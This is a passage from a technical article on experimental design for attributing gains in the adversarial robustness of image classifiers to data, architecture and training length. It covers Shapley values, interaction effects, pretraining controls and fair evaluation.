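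Averaging over all orders removes the dependence on order. The result is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With two factors, it gives each one half of the interaction:

$$\bar D=D_0+\tfrac{1}{2}I,\qquad \bar A=A_0+\tfrac{1}{2}I$$

For the generated images, this attributes 4.485 points to data and 2.855 to architecture. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values to divide progress on ImageNet among compute, data and algorithms, and found that algorithms were roughly as important as compute.

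The average is a convention for sharing credit between the two factors, and it doesn't predict the effect of changing only one. A team that keeps its WideResNet-28-10 and moves to 50 million images should expect a gain of 3.82 points, not the average of 4.485. Researchers should publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate whichever split they need.

### Training length as a third factor

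The figures for 50 million images also include the effect of a different training recipe. The smaller network trained for 1,600 epochs and the larger one for 2,000, instead of 400 for each, and both used larger batches. When the smaller network trained on 50 million images with the original settings, it reached 64.53%, a gain of 1.18 points. The other 2.64 points appeared only with longer training and larger batches.

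Even the 1.18 points don't measure the effect of quantity alone, because the experimenters chose the million images as the best-scoring fifth of five million but didn't filter the 50 million. They also published no comparison with equal training for the larger network, so its extra gain of 1.33 points can't be attributed solely to an interaction between data and architecture.

The best training length also depends on the number of images, as the same paper's robust accuracies for a WideResNet-28-10 with early stopping illustrate.

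| Generated images | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.57% | 53.13% | −1.44 |
| 20 million | 63.69% | 65.66% | +1.97 |

The images add 9.1 points at 400 epochs and 12.5 at 800, so a study of data and architecture has to treat the training recipe as a third factor. Training every combination of two versions of each factor then takes eight networks instead of four, and k factors take 2ᵏ.

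### A sound study, step by step

1. Choose at least two types of architecture, such as Wide ResNets and vision transformers, and train each in several sizes. Match the sizes across types by computation per image, so that a difference between types isn't really a difference in size.
2. Shuffle the extra images once and take nested subsets, so that each larger set contains all the smaller ones. Random order keeps average relevance constant, unlike ranking by a classifier's confidence.
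3. Remove test images and near-duplicates of them from the extra data. If 2% of the test images were in the extra set, and the network's robust accuracy on them rose from 55% to 100%, the apparent data effect would grow by 0.9 points.
4. Tune every combination of architecture and dataset with the same effort, using held-out images.
5. Compare the combinations once after an equal number of weight updates, which isolates the value of more varied images. Compare them again after training each until its held-out robust accuracy stops improving, which shows what the data can contribute when training makes full use of it.
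6. Use early stopping in every run, so that robust overfitting doesn't weaken only the networks with little data.
7. Repeat every combination with several random seeds.
8. Test every network with AutoAttack and with an adaptive attack, designed for that particular architecture.

The measured effect of extra data depends partly on how training is tuned, including the batch size. Gowal and colleagues tried four batch sizes, with and without extra photographs. With the same batch size in both conditions, the data effect ranges from 5.9 to 7.8 points. The best batch size was 512 without the extra photographs and 1,024 with them. Using the best size for each condition gives an effect of 6.7 points, almost a point less than the main comparison above. Some of this variation is chance, because most of these settings had only two runs.

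"The same effort" can mean an equal number of tuning trials or an equal amount of compute. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* chose equal compute because practitioners work within a budget. An equal number of trials is better for separating the effect of data from that of architecture, because equal compute gives large networks less tuning. Either is better than using a single setting for every network, as several earlier robustness benchmarks did.

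The number of seeds needed depends on how small an interaction the researchers want to detect. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s and each combination has r runs, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√r. With s = 0.25 points and four runs per combination, the 95% margin of error is about half a point. Four architectures, five dataset sizes, two training lengths and four seeds make 160 runs before any tuning. This is feasible on CIFAR-10, where Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks and Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320.

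Every network in the two-by-two table needs to be tested with a strong attack, because a weak one can make data and architecture appear to interact when they don't. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with extra photographs and the MART loss, and its accuracy was 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% under stronger attacks. If that network were in such a table and were the only one affected by misleading gradients, the weak attack would exaggerate the interaction by about ten points.

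### Controls for pretraining

Three conditions can separate the effect of the new images from that of the extra training and better starting weights. All end with the same adversarial training on the target dataset:

| Condition | First stage |
|---|---|
| Random start | None |
| Target-only start | Training on the target images |
| Pretrained start | The same kind of training, for as many updates, on another dataset |

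The gain of the target-only start over the random start measures the benefit of better starting weights and extra training. Any further gain from the pretrained start comes from the new images. Singh and colleagues used a target-only start when they began from ordinary ImageNet-1k weights, which added 4.5 to 7.3 points without any new images. If the first stage uses adversarial training, the target-only start also needs early stopping, because robust overfitting would otherwise make the new images look more valuable than they are.

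Researchers can test which properties of the new images matter by changing the dataset while keeping the number of new images and the number of updates fixed. They can also remove the classes related to the target task, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Because this also makes the dataset smaller, a control run should remove the same number of images from unrelated classes.

### Two designs from other questions

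Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, applied such controls to natural distribution shift, in which the test images were taken under different conditions from the training images rather than altered by an attacker. They pretrained several types of convolutional network, fine-tuned them to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on photographs from cameras in new places. They measured effective robustness, which is how much a network's accuracy in the new places exceeds what its accuracy in the familiar ones would predict.

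They varied one property of the pretraining data at a time:

- Quantity had the largest effect. Pretraining on only 25,000 images gave clearly more robustness than no pretraining, but 5,000 images gave almost none.
- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly. Even with five classes, pretraining still helped.
- With the total fixed at 60,000 images, having more classes or more images per class made no difference.
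- Pretraining on about 600,000 pictures of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on about 600,000 pictures of animals, although the target task contained only animals.
- With 150,000 images, pictures from a diffusion model worked as well as photographs, and computer-generated fractal patterns worked much less well.

Holding the total amount of data fixed while changing its content would also suit studies of adversarial robustness. The conclusion about quantity is less secure than the others because Ramanujan and colleagues describe pretraining for 90 epochs throughout. If that includes the subsets, a network pretrained on 25,000 images had about a fiftieth as many weight updates as one pretrained on all of ImageNet. These findings may not hold under attack, since pretraining without attacks builds features that an attacker can exploit.

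A 2026 experiment on language models crossed data with architecture by combining seven training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven text collections from the same years. Each recipe included that year's architecture, optimiser and other settings. All 49 combinations were trained with the same compute budget and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Adding one number for the recipe and one for the text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests little interaction. The other 12% mixes interaction with noise, and the two can't be separated because each combination was run only once.

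The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects were independent, changing both would reduce it by a factor of about 44. The measured joint improvement was 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over the six years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall among changes to the model and its training, which together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

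Robust accuracy raises the same issue. If data lifts one network from 50% to 60% and another from 80% to 84%, the gains differ by six percentage points, but both networks make a fifth fewer errors. Researchers should choose which measure to use before they see the results. The additive scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues assumes no interaction when the measure is loss.

The crossed design can also be used to study robustness, but the language-model experiment involved no attacks, so its results don't show the relative sizes of the two effects on robustness. Its text collections differed in filtering as well as size, so its "data effect" doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

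### When an architecture can't learn from little data

Some combinations of architecture and dataset in a crossed study may not give meaningful results. Vision transformers usually need a lot of data, and *SORA* (2026) notes that they generally do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets. If a transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 has low robustness, the cause may therefore be poor training rather than a limit of the architecture.

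One bad cell can distort the results considerably. Wu and colleagues' transformer gained 16.9 points from generated images, but its baseline of 56.9% was probably too low. If early stopping and better tuning had raised that baseline to 60%, the gain would have been 13.8 points, and any interaction calculated from it would also have shrunk by 3.1 points. The averaged data effect would have changed by half as much.

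Robust accuracy on the training images helps to show why a network scored poorly. If it is low, training has failed or the network is too small, and the researchers should try another recipe or size before concluding that it needs more data. If it is high but robust accuracy on new images is low, the network has overfitted. If that gap persists after careful tuning and early stopping, the low score is a real result, because the interaction is meant to capture an architecture's need for more data.

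Sometimes no training recipe works for a particular combination of architecture and dataset. Mei and Lin point out that Shapley values require every combination to be runnable and meaningful, and they recommend treating inputs that depend on each other as one. If the new architecture can't be trained on the small dataset, the other three combinations still give the data effect for the old architecture and the architecture effect on the large dataset, but not the interaction or the average effects over the two orders in which data and architecture can be changed.

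It is usually better to start with the smallest dataset on which every architecture trains reliably, and to limit the conclusions to the range tested. An architecture's advantage can change a lot even within such a range. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older kind of language model, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.
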